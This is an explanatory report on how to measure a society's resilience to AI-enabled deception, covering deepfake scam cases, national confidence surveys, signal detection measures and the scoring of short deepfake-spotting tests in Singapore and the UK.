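# Measuring how well a society resists AI-enabled deception

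## What resilience to AI-enabled deception is and how it can be measured

Resilience to AI-enabled deception is a society's capacity to prevent harm from fakes made with AI and to repair the harm that still occurs. Synthetic media is any image, audio, video or text that AI made or altered. Criminals use it to impersonate relatives, employers and officials, and propagandists use it to fabricate events. Deepfakes are synthetic images, audio or video that convincingly misrepresent a person or event. In a national survey in Singapore, 78% of respondents were confident that they could identify deepfakes, but only 25% could tell fake videos from real ones in a test (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *CSA's 2024 Cybersecurity Public Awareness Survey Shows an Improvement*, 2025).

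*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) did much to shape the idea of resilience as something a society can build up. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread, through measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects, and resilience as the ability to keep adapting. This definition holds the threat constant, which complicates measurement because real threats change. For example, if a country's losses fall because a gang of scammers has moved its business elsewhere, the country has not become more resilient.

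### From the fake to the harm

A fake does harm in several steps, and a society can interrupt it at any of them. The fake has to reach someone, who may or may not doubt it, check it (for example, by calling the supposed caller back on a known number), and then pay, click or share. Even after that, a bank, a platform or a relative may stop the harm, for instance by holding the payment. The order can vary. For example, a company that requires a second signature on every large transfer checks before anyone has doubts.

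A case from March 2025 went through nearly the whole chain. A scammer posing as a company executive contacted the finance director of a multinational corporation on WhatsApp, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025). Mothership's *Finance director in S'pore transfers S$670,000 to scammers who used deepfake* (2025) gives the later steps. After a call and some exchanges with a supposed lawyer, the director paid about US$499,000 into an account controlled by the scammers on 26 March, and they moved the money to Hong Kong. The director realised what had happened only when they asked for another US$1.4 million the next day, and then alerted the bank, which alerted the police. On 28 March, police in Singapore and Hong Kong traced and withheld the money. The case would correctly count as a failure on a measure of the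 director's ability to spot a fake, yet add almost nothing to a measure of final losses.

Some invented figures show how the links combine. Suppose 10,000 people get a call in which a relative's cloned voice asks for money. Of these, 6,000 are doubtful and hang up. The other 4,000 believe the call, but 1,000 of them ring their relative back anyway. One in ten of the remaining 3,000 pays. Banks stop half of these 300 payments, so 150 people lose money. If training cuts the number of believers by a tenth, to 3,600, the number of people who lose money also falls by a tenth, to 135. If banks instead stop two-thirds of the payments, it falls to 100. This probably overstates the benefit of training, since it assumes that the people who benefit were as likely to pay as everybody else. Training that mostly reaches careful people would raise the average test score but barely change losses.

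Researchers and governments draw on five main kinds of evidence, which bear on different parts of the chain.

| Evidence | What someone records | Part of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence question | People's opinion of their own ability | None directly |
| Test | Whether people who know they are looking for fakes can pick them out | Doubt |
| Field test (a harmless simulated scam sent to people in daily life) | Clicks, replies, payments attempted, reports made | Doubt, checking and action together |
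| Loss record | Cases and sums that victims report | The end of the chain, where someone reported it |
| Country index | Proxies for a country's exposure and defences | Conditions around the whole chain |

Loss records measure the harm most directly, but they are hard to interpret. Singapore's cyber agency received about 4,800 reports of phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted body to obtain passwords or money) in 2025, 21% fewer than in 2024. The agency cautioned that many incidents go unreported, particularly those without a financial loss (Xinhua, *Singapore reports decline in phishing cases but warns figures may understate threat*, 2026), so the attempts that people resisted are the most likely to be missing. Scam cases and losses in Singapore also fell in the first half of 2026 (CNA, *Overall scam cases, losses in Singapore fall in first half of 2026*, 2026). Fewer attempts, warier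 people, quicker banks or less reporting could each produce such a fall, and the totals can't distinguish between these causes.

A country index covers a great deal but measures resilience to deception only indirectly. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing a country's vulnerability (background conditions that expose it to harm), its coping capacity (resources for responding right after a shock) and its adaptive capacity (policies that reduce risk over the longer run). These can't be observed directly, so assessors choose proxies, such as the number of users of the code-sharing site GitHub for the supply of cybersecurity professionals. When Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, they had no baseline for judging whether the country's resilience was adequate, and many of their sources were themselves rankings. Their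 example covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. An index of resilience to deception would need its own proxies, and evidence that they track that resilience.

Individual skill is one part of a society's resilience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes among its goals both the public's ability to avoid scams and fake content and the ability of institutions to recover from disruption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts protective measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. For synthetic media, its examples include media literacy and disclosure of synthetic content (resist), automatic detection and labelling on platforms (absorb), corrections and notices to the public (recover) and legal liability (adapt). Of these, only media literacy is a skill that tests of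 individuals could measure. Newsrooms that verify footage before broadcasting it and banks that delay unusual payments protect people who would fail such tests, and services that help victims recover their accounts limit the damage afterwards. How much each of these measures contributes is largely unknown. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, concrete evidence on whether resilience measures work against AI risks is scarce.

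### Made by AI, true, or safe to act on

Studies in this field measure three easily confused judgements: whether AI made the content, whether the content is true, and whether it is safe to do what the sender asks. The third matters most in a scam. The answer to one often does not determine the others. A real photograph of a flood misleads if someone posts it under the name of the wrong town. An AI-generated picture of a planned bridge is honest if the caption explains what it is. When a fraudster telephones in their own voice, the audio is authentic, but it is still unsafe to do what they ask.

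*The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024), conducted for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, used a web-based game to test how well 40,765 people in 21 countries could recognise true and false claims. People wrote some of the claims and AI wrote others, and the AI-written claims included both true statements and disinformation. Players therefore had to judge whether a claim was true rather than who wrote it, and would have lost points by rejecting every claim that sounded machine-written.

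That habit does more harm outside a game. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of public reactions in Sudan's conflict, distinguishes deepfakes, which lead people to believe something false, from perceived deepfakes, which lead them to reject something true. People who have learned that any video might be fake can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. On a test with no genuine items, they would appear vigilant.

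Provenance labels only help establish where content came from. Content credentials, the best-known kind, attach a record of a file's origin when someone creates it. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, point out that a screen capture can strip this record, and that even an intact record shows nothing about intent. They also describe an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive that failed because the target asked a question that relied on shared knowledge, not because of how the voice sounded.

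Police advice can work in the same way. After scammers impersonated senior officials on a video call, the Singapore Police Force's *Footage from Zoom video conference involving impersonation of senior government officials* (2026) said that fakes can be difficult to tell from authentic content. It then listed what government officials never do by email, phone or video call: ask for a money transfer or bank login details, ask people to install apps from unofficial stores, or transfer a call to the police. Someone who knows this list can refuse such a request without judging whether the video is real, so they might do badly on a deepfake test and still be quite hard to defraud.

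### Validity and reliability

A reliable test gives the same person about the same score on another day or with another set of equally hard items. Short tests tend to be less reliable because luck affects their scores more. Someone who guesses blindly whether each of four videos is real or fake has a 31% chance of getting at least three right. With twenty videos, the chance of getting at least fifteen right, the same proportion, is about 2%.

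Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what its makers claim it measures. It depends on the interpretation, so scores on a video test may be strong evidence of who notices a face swap but weak evidence of who would pay a scammer. A reliable measure is not necessarily valid. People might rate their own ability to recognise false content identically every year, yet Lesher and colleagues found that unconfident respondents recognised it as well as confident ones did.

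Ho and colleagues describe two gaps between a good test result and a claim about protection. They discuss automated deepfake detectors, but the argument also applies to people. External validity is whether test performance holds up with other generators, with compressed video, or on a phone line. Consequential validity concerns what happens after a correct detection. Even a perfect detector of synthetic media would not guarantee protection, because the warning may come after the victim has paid, or the victim may ignore it.

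Ho and colleagues' remedy is to score whole interactions. The attack prevention rate is the share of attacks in which the target never completes the harmful action, and the benign pass-through rate is the share of legitimate interactions that proceed without needless interruption. Because many attacks fail even without a defence, they would subtract the prevention rate in a comparison group that lacks it. A public education campaign could be tested the same way, by randomly assigning people to receive the training or not and then sending both groups the same simulated scam. The proposal is conceptual, and Ho and colleagues have not yet built the benchmark.

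A test can also become less valid over time. The Singapore survey reported in The Star's *Three in four in Singapore not able to identify deepfake content* (2025) took place in October 2024, and a test built from one year's fakes may represent the next year's poorly. The difficulty of an unchanged item can also shift between surveys, a problem known as item drift, for instance as people learn what to look for.

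### Telling skill from suspicion

Suppose a researcher shows 20 fake and 20 genuine videos to two people, Mira and Tom. Mira, who is suspicious of everything, labels 18 of the fakes and 12 of the genuine videos as fake. Tom, who is trusting, labels 8 of the fakes and 2 of the genuine videos as fake. Each of them gets 26 of the 40 right. If the researcher had shown only the fakes, Mira would have scored 90% and Tom 40%, and Mira would have looked far more skilled.

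Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two things that this comparison mixes together. The hit rate, H, is the share of fake videos that a person calls fake, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of genuine videos that the person calls fake. The theory assumes that each video gives the viewer an impression of how fake it looks, and that these impressions follow one bell-shaped distribution for fakes and another for genuine videos. Fakes look more fake on average, but the distributions overlap. The viewer sets a threshold and answers "fake" to any video whose impression is above it.

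Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, measures response bias: how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between those centres. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1.

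| | Mira | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy on all 40 videos | 65% | 65% |
| z(H) | 1.28 | −0.25 |
| z(F) | 0.25 | −1.28 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Criterion, c | −0.77 | +0.77 |

Mira and Tom are equally good at telling fakes from genuine videos, but they put the threshold in different places. A person with a negative c leans towards "fake", and a person with a positive c leans towards "real". Someone with a d′ of 0 cannot tell fakes from genuine videos. With a neutral threshold and equal numbers of fake and genuine items, a d′ of 1 gives about 69% accuracy and a d′ of 2 about 84%.

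In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues argue for using these measures on news. They argue that careful reasoning should appear in sensitivity and partisanship in the criterion, because people accept stories that suit their politics and reject those that don't, whether or not they are true. (They count a real story judged real as a hit, so a positive c in their figures means suspicion.) In *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill*, Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026) also analyse sensitivity and response bias separately, in a survey across 19 European and American countries on claims about Russia's war against Ukraine.

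A public campaign that made Tom answer like Mira would raise the share of fakes he catches from 40% to 90% without improving his skill, and he would reject six times as many genuine videos. There may be some sign of this in Singapore, where 66% of respondents identified all the phishing content but only 13% correctly sorted all the phishing and legitimate content, although a perfect score is harder to get on a longer list.

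In this simple form, the measures assume that impressions of fake and genuine items are equally spread out. They also can't be calculated directly from a proportion of 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. One standard fix replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items of that kind. This lowers a perfect hit rate only slightly with 20 fakes, to 0.975, but with two fakes the rate falls to 0.75, and the individual's d′ then depends more on the correction than on how well the individual performed.

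Someone's d′ and c are also not enough to predict how they will fare in daily life, because that depends on the base rate, the share of items that are fake. Half of the videos in the invented test were fake. If Mira and Tom instead watch 1,000 videos of which 10 are fake, and respond exactly as before, Mira catches 9 fakes and wrongly rejects 594 genuine videos, for an accuracy of about 41%. Tom catches 4 fakes and wrongly rejects 99 genuine videos, for an accuracy of about 90%. Mira may still be safer than Tom despite her lower accuracy if one missed fake can empty a savings account.

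Organisations that screen calls or payments also face many false alarms when attacks are rare. Ho and colleagues consider a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions through. When one interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of the defence's interventions stop a real one. At one in 1,000, the share falls to 8.3%, or roughly eleven false alarms for every attack stopped, and at one in 10,000 it falls to 0.9%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how disruptive the intervention is. Many more false alarms can be justified for a callback before a large transfer than for blocking routine calls.

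## What people say about their own ability, and whether it predicts performance

Calculating someone's sensitivity or criterion requires a test with right answers. Many national surveys instead ask people how good they are at recognising AI-generated content. A question like this, which asks people to rate their own ability, habits or experience, is called a self-report item.

People's stated confidence in their own ability varies widely between surveys. In 2024, 34% of UK adults who had heard of AI felt confident recognising AI-generated content online, according to the *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Ofcom's *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024) describes a poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over in which only 9% felt confident recognising deepfakes. In November 2025, 71% of US adults had at least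 some confidence that they could recognise AI-generated videos, according to the polling company Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*.

The American and British polls covered different content and different groups of people, and they used different cutoffs for counting someone as "confident", so Americans are probably not eight times as confident as Britons.

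### What counts as confident

Three American polls from 2025 measured people's confidence in recognizing AI-generated content, each with different wording. In June, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults how confident they were that they "would be able to tell if these things were made by artificial intelligence" or by people. Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reports a July and August poll that asked 1,509 adults how confident they were that they "can tell whether content (text, images, or video) was generated by AI". In November, Verasight asked 1,000 adults about their confidence "in your ability to recognize AI-generated videos when you see them".

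| Poll | Content | Answers, from most to least confident |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Pictures, video and text | Extremely 3%, very 9%, somewhat 35%, not too 35%, not at all 18% |
| Verasight, July–August | Text, images or video | Very 16%, somewhat 41%, not very 21%, not at all 12%, not sure 10% |
| Verasight, November | Videos | Completely 11%, fairly 34%, somewhat 26%, slightly 16%, not at all 13% |

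In the November poll, the share of people counted as confident could be 11%, 45%, 71% or 87%, depending on how many of the answers above "not at all" are included. That range is wider than the gap between Ofcom's 9% and Verasight's 71%. In Pew Research Center's survey, the same choice gives a share between 3% and 82%. Pew highlighted the 53% who were not too or not at all confident.

Using the same cut-off narrows the gap between Pew and Verasight's November poll only a little. Counting the top three of five answers gives 47% for Pew and 71% for Verasight, while counting only the top two gives 12% and 45%. The labels could explain some of the remaining gap, since the second answer was "very confident" for Pew and "fairly confident" for Verasight, and people may find it easier to call themselves fairly confident. Verasight also asked only about video, and asked five months later. Pew's respondents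 saw the confidence question on the same screen as one about how important it was to them to be able to tell, which may have affected their answers.

Verasight's two polls can't show whether confidence changed, because they offered different answer choices. The figure was 57% in the summer and 71% in November, less than four months later. But "somewhat confident" was the second-highest of four answers in the summer and the middle of five in November, so it covered different people. The summer poll also let people say they were not sure, and leaving them out would raise its figure to 63%. To measure the effect of wording properly, a pollster would have to give each version of the question to a randomly chosen half of one sample.

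European figures have a similar problem. In a July 2022 Eurobarometer survey (the European Union's regular opinion poll), 12% of respondents were "very confident" that they could spot disinformation and 52% were "somewhat confident". *Recognising disinformation in the EU* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2023) therefore describes a confident majority. Euronews (2026) reports that only 12% felt confident in the 2025 survey. That matches the share who chose the top answer in 2022, so the article may have counted only the top answer. If so, the apparent drop in confidence comes from how the answers were counted.

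More recent polls define the ability in other ways. In Ofcom's 2026 report, 44% were confident in spotting AI-generated content and 31% were unsure or neutral, according to the news site ISPreview. A CNET survey also found 44%, among US adults who use social media (O'Rourke, *Can You Identify AI Content?*, 2026). AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, based on a poll conducted in July and August 2026, found that only 20% of Americans said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. This question is about accuracy, while most of the others are about whether AI made the content. None of these polls asked people whether they would refuse to send money to a caller who sounded like their boss.

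### Deepfakes people don't know they saw

Surveys also ask people about their exposure to deepfakes and disinformation. In Ofcom's June 2024 poll, 43% of people aged 16 and over said they had seen a deepfake in the previous six months. In 2025, 36% of Europeans said they had been exposed to disinformation often or very often in the previous week, up from 28% in 2022.

People can report only the deepfakes they recognised or were later told about. Self-reported totals therefore miss the most successful ones. They also include genuine videos that people mistook for fakes.

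The invented viewers Mira and Tom show how far off the answers can be. Each saw 1,000 videos, ten of which were deepfakes. The suspicious Mira labelled 603 as fake and the trusting Tom labelled 103, so their answers about how many deepfakes they had seen would differ by a factor of six. If generators improved so much that Tom caught one of the ten fakes instead of four, his count would fall from 103 to 100. He would be missing more deepfakes, but his answer would suggest that he had seen slightly fewer.

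Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*. They showed British participants five videos without mentioning deepfakes, then asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. About a third said they had, whether or not one of the videos was a deepfake. Even when every video was genuine, people who already knew about deepfakes were about 14 percentage points more likely to report something odd. A campaign that taught the public that deepfakes exist could therefore raise reported exposure without any change in actual exposure.

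In Ofcom's long-running interviews with 20 adults, most of the AI-generated images and videos that participants remembered were obvious jokes, such as clips of the England football manager Gareth Southgate from the 2024 European Championship. Many participants realised that they might have missed more convincing examples. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences* carefully describes the poll result as the share who "believed" they had encountered a deepfake.

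This also complicates comparisons between groups. Ofcom reported that men, younger adults and people in higher social grades were more likely to say they encounter misinformation or deepfakes. These groups may see more of this content, notice more of it, or suspect more of what they see.

Survey questions about protective habits also often cover only information that people already suspect. In June 2026, Eurobarometer asked people what they usually do about online information that they "think might be false or misleading". A third said they compare it with other sources, and nearly as many said they ignore it. Someone who checks every post they suspect may still be easy to fool if they suspect few posts.

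### Are confident people better at it?

A confidence question could be informative in three largely independent ways. People who are more confident might also perform better, average confidence might match average performance, or confidence might rise and fall with ability over time.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla expect to score 90%, 80% and 70% on a test of spotting fakes, but score 70%, 60% and 50%. Their expectations rank them correctly but are 20 points too high. A year later, the fakes are harder to spot and everyone scores 10 points lower, but their expectations haven't changed. Asking how well they expect to do would still rank them correctly, but it wouldn't reveal the decline.

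Most research on individuals tests whether people who rate their own ability higher also perform better. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), participants judged whether each of 20 portraits was a photograph or AI-generated, then rated their detection ability on a five-point scale. Those who rated themselves higher tended to be more accurate. Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.408 for people using phones and 0.269 for people using computers. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pooled both groups and reported 0.379 for 1,667 people.

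With a correlation of 0.379, confidence is a useful predictor of accuracy but far from a substitute for a test. If both follow a bell-shaped distribution, the more confident of two randomly chosen people would also be the more accurate about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Age explains only part of the correlation. Older participants were both less confident and less accurate, but among phone users, confidence still predicted accuracy after Kim and Kim allowed for age, sex, experience with AI and the cues that people said they used. The timing of the self-ratings is a harder problem. Participants rated themselves after seeing the 20 portraits, so someone who found the test easy could have based the rating on that. A pollster who asks people to rate themselves without testing them first might find a weaker link. The participants had also chosen to take a game-like online test,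 which many of them presumably found because a friend had shared it.

Lewis and colleagues found no link between confidence and performance. They warned 365 other participants that at least one of five videos was a deepfake and asked them to pick out the fakes. Their regression implies that 23% of participants with high confidence picked out only the deepfake, against 21% with medium confidence and 22% with low confidence. The OECD's Truth Quest survey found no link either. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, describe earlier research as mixed, with many reports of confident mistakes and some reports of a modest positive link.

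The null result from Lewis and colleagues is compatible with no link between confidence and performance, but also with a fairly useful one. Highly confident and unconfident participants differed by about one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −13 to +14 points. After adjustment for other characteristics, such as age and internet use, highly confident participants did 8 or 9 points better than the rest, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

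More confident people may do better on one task and worse on another. In the 2022 Eurobarometer survey, confidence fell with age. Accuracy on the portraits also fell with age, so confidence would rank age groups correctly there. It would rank them wrongly on the deepfake in Lewis and colleagues' study, which older participants were more likely to pick out, and on Ofcom's mock scam email, to which people over 65 responded more safely than average.

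People's descriptions of their methods are also a weak guide to their accuracy. In the CNET survey, 60% of social media users said they look for visual clues such as odd lighting or distorted hands, while only 25% said they search for the image elsewhere. In the portrait study, participants marked which of nine visual cues they had used. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and device, only skin and surface texture was associated with higher accuracy. People who relied on the eyes or on garbled text did worse. A painting-like look was an even more popular cue than texture, but those who used it were not reliably more accurate.

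### How a short test hides a link

Luck in the test and carelessness in answering the confidence question both blur the relationship between them. Psychologists call this attenuation, and a simple formula describes it:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the question)

Here r is the correlation, and reliability is expressed as the share of the differences between people's scores that doesn't come from luck.

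Suppose the true correlation between confidence and skill is 0.5, the test has a reliability of 0.2, and the confidence question has a reliability of 0.6. The expected observed correlation is then 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.6), or about 0.17. From that result, a researcher might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that confidence has little to do with skill.

Figures from the portrait study suggest that a reliability of 0.2 is realistic for a short test. The 764 participants in their twenties got 88.5% right on average, with a standard deviation of 10.0 percentage points. If they had all been equally skilled, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 7.1 points on 20 portraits. Reliability is the share of the variance, the square of the standard deviation, that is not due to luck. Luck accounts for about 51 of the 100 squared points, so the reliability is about 0.49.

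The standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts how a test's reliability changes with its length. Multiplying the length by k changes the reliability from R to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). Cutting the test from 20 portraits to four (k = 0.2) would lower its reliability to 0.16, and cutting it to one would lower it to about 0.05. These are rough estimates for one age group, and a sample with a wider range of ability would give higher reliabilities.

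Lewis and colleagues gave each participant a single task, which they either passed or failed. If that task was about as reliable as one portrait, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.09. A study with 365 participants would miss a correlation that small more than half the time. Unreliable measurement doesn't explain every null result, though, because a very large sample can detect even a greatly weakened correlation.

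Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation. If the test and the confidence question in the portrait study both had a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation of 0.379 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.63. That estimate is probably too high, because the formula assumes that luck on the test is unrelated to errors in the confidence rating, and people who happened to be shown easy portraits may have felt more capable afterwards.

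### Is the average level right?

A researcher can call a population overconfident only if confidence and performance are measured in the same units. "Fairly confident" doesn't correspond to any particular score, so the size of Singapore's gap between confidence and performance depends on which answers counted as confident and which scores counted as passing. An easier test would have produced a smaller gap even if people were no better at judging their own ability.

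General digital skills raise the same difficulty. According to Greenberg, 81% of respondents in Ofcom's 2026 report were confident about recognising advertising. In Ofcom's 2024 test, only 51% of search engine users could identify the sponsored links among search results. The gap may reflect overconfidence, but sponsored links are among the less conspicuous kinds of advertising, and people may have been thinking of banners and television-style commercials when they rated their confidence.

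Chen and Goh compared confidence with accuracy more directly by asking 195 young adults how confident they were after each of four videos. The participants correctly identified 79% of genuine videos and 72% of deepfakes. Although they were less accurate on deepfakes, their average confidence was nearly identical, at 3.57 out of 5 for genuine videos and 3.56 for deepfakes.

It is less clear whether these participants were overconfident overall. Their average confidence rating of about 3.57 is 71% of the maximum, but only 64% of the way from the lowest rating to the highest. Both figures are below their overall accuracy of 76%, which would make them slightly underconfident. Chen and Goh also calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. It was larger for deepfakes (0.32) than for genuine videos (0.24). With so few videos per person,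 much of this error is unavoidable. Someone who is 75% sure about each of two videos, and who is right 75% of the time in the long run, would still have an average error of about 0.28, because accuracy on two videos can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Short tests are much better at measuring the average ability of a large group than the ability of each person in it. The Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) covered 2,008 registered voters aged 18 to 34 in March 2026. Dozier (2026) reports in *Gen Z's Ability to Detect AI Is Far Lower Than You'd Expect* that respondents saw two headshots from a stock-photo library and two made by Google's image generator. Most young voters were confident that they could detect AI-generated content, but Dozier reports that 80% of them identified AI images only half the time. This test can show that young voters as a group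 are poor at recognising such headshots. It can't show which of them are overconfident, since one in four people guessing at random would identify both AI images correctly. It also tested only headshots, a narrow part of the AI-generated content that respondents had said they could detect.

A simple improvement would be to ask people, after a test, how many items they think they got right. Their estimate could then be compared directly with their score, without depending on how each person interprets a word like "fairly".

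### Does confidence track change?

Ofcom has asked UK adults similar questions for several years. Confidence in recognising AI-generated content rose from 27% in 2023 to 34% in 2024 and 44% in the 2026 report. The share responding safely to the mock scam email fell from 88% in 2022 to 86% in 2023, 83% in 2024 and 82% in the 2026 report, a decline that anyone monitoring resilience by confidence alone would have missed.

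The two trends may be compatible, because recognising AI-generated content and handling a scam email are different skills, and people could have become better at one and worse at the other. But confidence could also have risen because people were getting used to AI, whether or not their skill improved. The share of UK adults who say they use AI tools rose from 23% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and 54% in the 2026 report. Using a chatbot to write emails may make people more comfortable with AI without teaching them to recognise a cloned voice.

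The group answering the question also changed. Ofcom asked only people who had heard of AI, who made up 74% of adults in 2023 and 81% in 2024. If everyone else counts as not confident, the share of all adults who were confident still rose, from about 20% to about 28%. In other cases, a change in who answers could produce a misleading trend, because newcomers to a topic can lower the average even when nobody's confidence has fallen.

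The correlation from the portrait study also doesn't show whether people notice when the fakes around them improve. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show this, because it compares different people who took the same test in the same period (Kim and colleagues call it a between-participant correlation). People would need some feedback to notice, and those who have been fooled often don't get any.

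### What self-report measures well

Asking people how well they can spot fakes is easier than testing them. One question takes a few seconds, needs no videos and fits into an existing survey. Pollsters can repeat it every year in dozens of countries without worrying that the answers will leak. A test needs new material, a balance of fake and genuine items, and enough of both to be reliable.

Surveys are also the natural way to find out what people worry about and what help they want. In a Eurobarometer survey from autumn 2025, 68% of respondents were highly concerned about misleading AI-generated content, according to Euronews (2026), which no performance test could have revealed. In Pew's poll, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell AI-generated content from human work, but only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could. Many people evidently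 feel they lack a skill they care about, whatever their true ability.

Such answers can inform policy directly. When Eurobarometer asked in June 2026 how to tackle disinformation, 44% favoured stronger sanctions against illegal content, 40% stronger rules for platforms, and 29% education and fact-checking. A government that planned to rely mainly on training the public would learn that many people would rather it first acted against illegal content or tightened the rules for platforms.

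Avoidance also matters, because people who stop believing genuine content are worse off even if no fake ever deceives them. In 2024, about half of the UK adults who had heard of AI told Ofcom they would be more likely to trust an article written by a human than one written by AI. Answers to questions like this show where people are withdrawing trust, but not whether they can tell which articles are trustworthy.

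Wording affects the answers to these questions as well. European Commission (2026) reports that 87% of Europeans agree that online manipulation, including deepfakes, threatens democracy. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and fewer might have raised the threat unprompted. Still, asking people is the best available way to measure how worried they are, though a rather poor way to measure their skill.

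Confidence can affect what people do. Chen and Goh cite research in which overconfident people visited untrustworthy websites more often and were less likely to check information elsewhere. These people may be a good target for training, but asking people how confident they are isn't enough to identify them, because people whose confidence is justified give the same answer.

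## National surveys in Singapore and the United Kingdom that add a practical test

Singapore's cyber agency and Ofcom both ask national samples how confident they are in their abilities and then test the same people. The surveys cover many other subjects, so the tests are short and the scoring method strongly affects the published figures.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore polled 1,050 people aged 15 and over in October 2024 and asked about deepfakes for the first time. About 63% had heard of them, and 27% had come across a deepfake scam. The 78% who felt confident they could spot deepfakes relied on signs such as suspicious content and lip movements that didn't match the sound. The agency then showed respondents deepfake and genuine videos, and 25% could tell them apart.

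### What the 25% could mean

The 25% appears to be the share of people who judged every video correctly. Its meaning depends on how many videos each person judged, which the agency's announcement doesn't include.

If the test used two videos, one fake and one genuine, someone who guessed on each would have a 25% chance of getting both right. The agency would therefore have found 25% even if no respondent could tell them apart. If respondents knew that exactly one of the two was fake, guessing would give 50%, and 25% would be worse than chance. With four videos, guessing would give only about 6%, and 25% would be good evidence of skill.

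| Number of videos | All correct by guessing | Average accuracy if everyone is equally good | Share with perfect skill if everyone else guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 6% | 71% | 20% |
| 6 | 2% | 79% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 87% | 25% |

The last two columns show two possible explanations for the same 25%, but there are others. For example, if a quarter of people could always tell real videos from fake ones and the rest called every video real, 25% would still judge both videos correctly, because anyone who calls every video real gets a pair with one real and one fake video wrong.

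A bias toward calling videos fake or toward calling them genuine lowers an all-correct score. On one fake and one genuine video, the suspicious Mira and the trusting Tom would each get both right 36% of the time. Someone with the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold would do so 49% of the time. People therefore can't easily raise their score by suspecting everything, but a low score could mean that they lack skill, trust too much or trust too little.

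Public discussion has treated the figure as a count of people who can spot deepfakes. Lingua Sinica's *Unsuspecting Singapore* reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, cited it in a speech on 16 July 2025 as the share of Singaporeans who can distinguish deepfakes from authentic videos. The headline of an article by Koh (2025), *3 out of 4 in Singapore cannot identify deepfake content*, overstates the result. Some of those three in four may have correctly identified the deepfake but mistaken a genuine video for a fake. Separate results for deepfakes and genuine videos would show whether this happened.

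The deepfake test has no trend yet. The agency ran its survey in 2020, 2022 and 2024 and published the last two editions the year after the fieldwork, so results from a 2026 edition would probably appear in 2027. Xinhua's *Only 4 in 10 professionals in Singapore confident in spotting AI misinformation* (2026) reports a newer poll, in which four in ten of 1,150 professionals, managers, executives and technicians were confident that they could distinguish accurate information from AI-generated misinformation. This result can't be compared with the 78% because the poll covered a different group of people and asked about accuracy, not deepfakes.

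### How scoring shapes the headline

The more items a test has, the fewer people will get every one right, even if they are fairly good at the task. *The rise of AI scams* (2025), from the British personal finance comparison site Finder, reported that fewer than 4% of Britons could tell real videos from deepfakes. Participants watched eight five-second clips of celebrities, and 3.7% got all eight right. But 57% got more than half right, compared with 36% expected from guessing. If everyone had a 59% chance of getting each clip right, about 57% would get more than half right and only 1.5% would get all eight. Average accuracy of around 60% is poor, but readers of the headline would probably imagine something much worse.

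ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that iProov, a company that sells biometric identity checks, tested 2,000 people in Britain and the United States on a set of real and fake items. Only 0.1% of them, about two people, identified every item correctly. Blind guessing would produce the same share on a ten-item test and a much smaller one on a longer test.

Veriff, another identity-checking company, commissioned a survey that used chance as the benchmark. Tarre (2026), in *Britons no better than Americans at spotting deepfakes*, reports that 53% of 1,000 UK adults aged 18 to 64 scored above chance and 32% below it. Pure guessing would put about equal numbers on each side, so the group had some skill. Of the 44% who were confident, nearly 29% scored below chance, which implies roughly 34% among everyone else. Confident people did a little better, but not by enough to make confidence a useful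 way to identify who can spot deepfakes.

Companies that sell identity checks benefit from showing that people can't detect fakes unaided. Their data may still be right, but this incentive is a reason to consider more than the most alarming score.

### Four videos from social media

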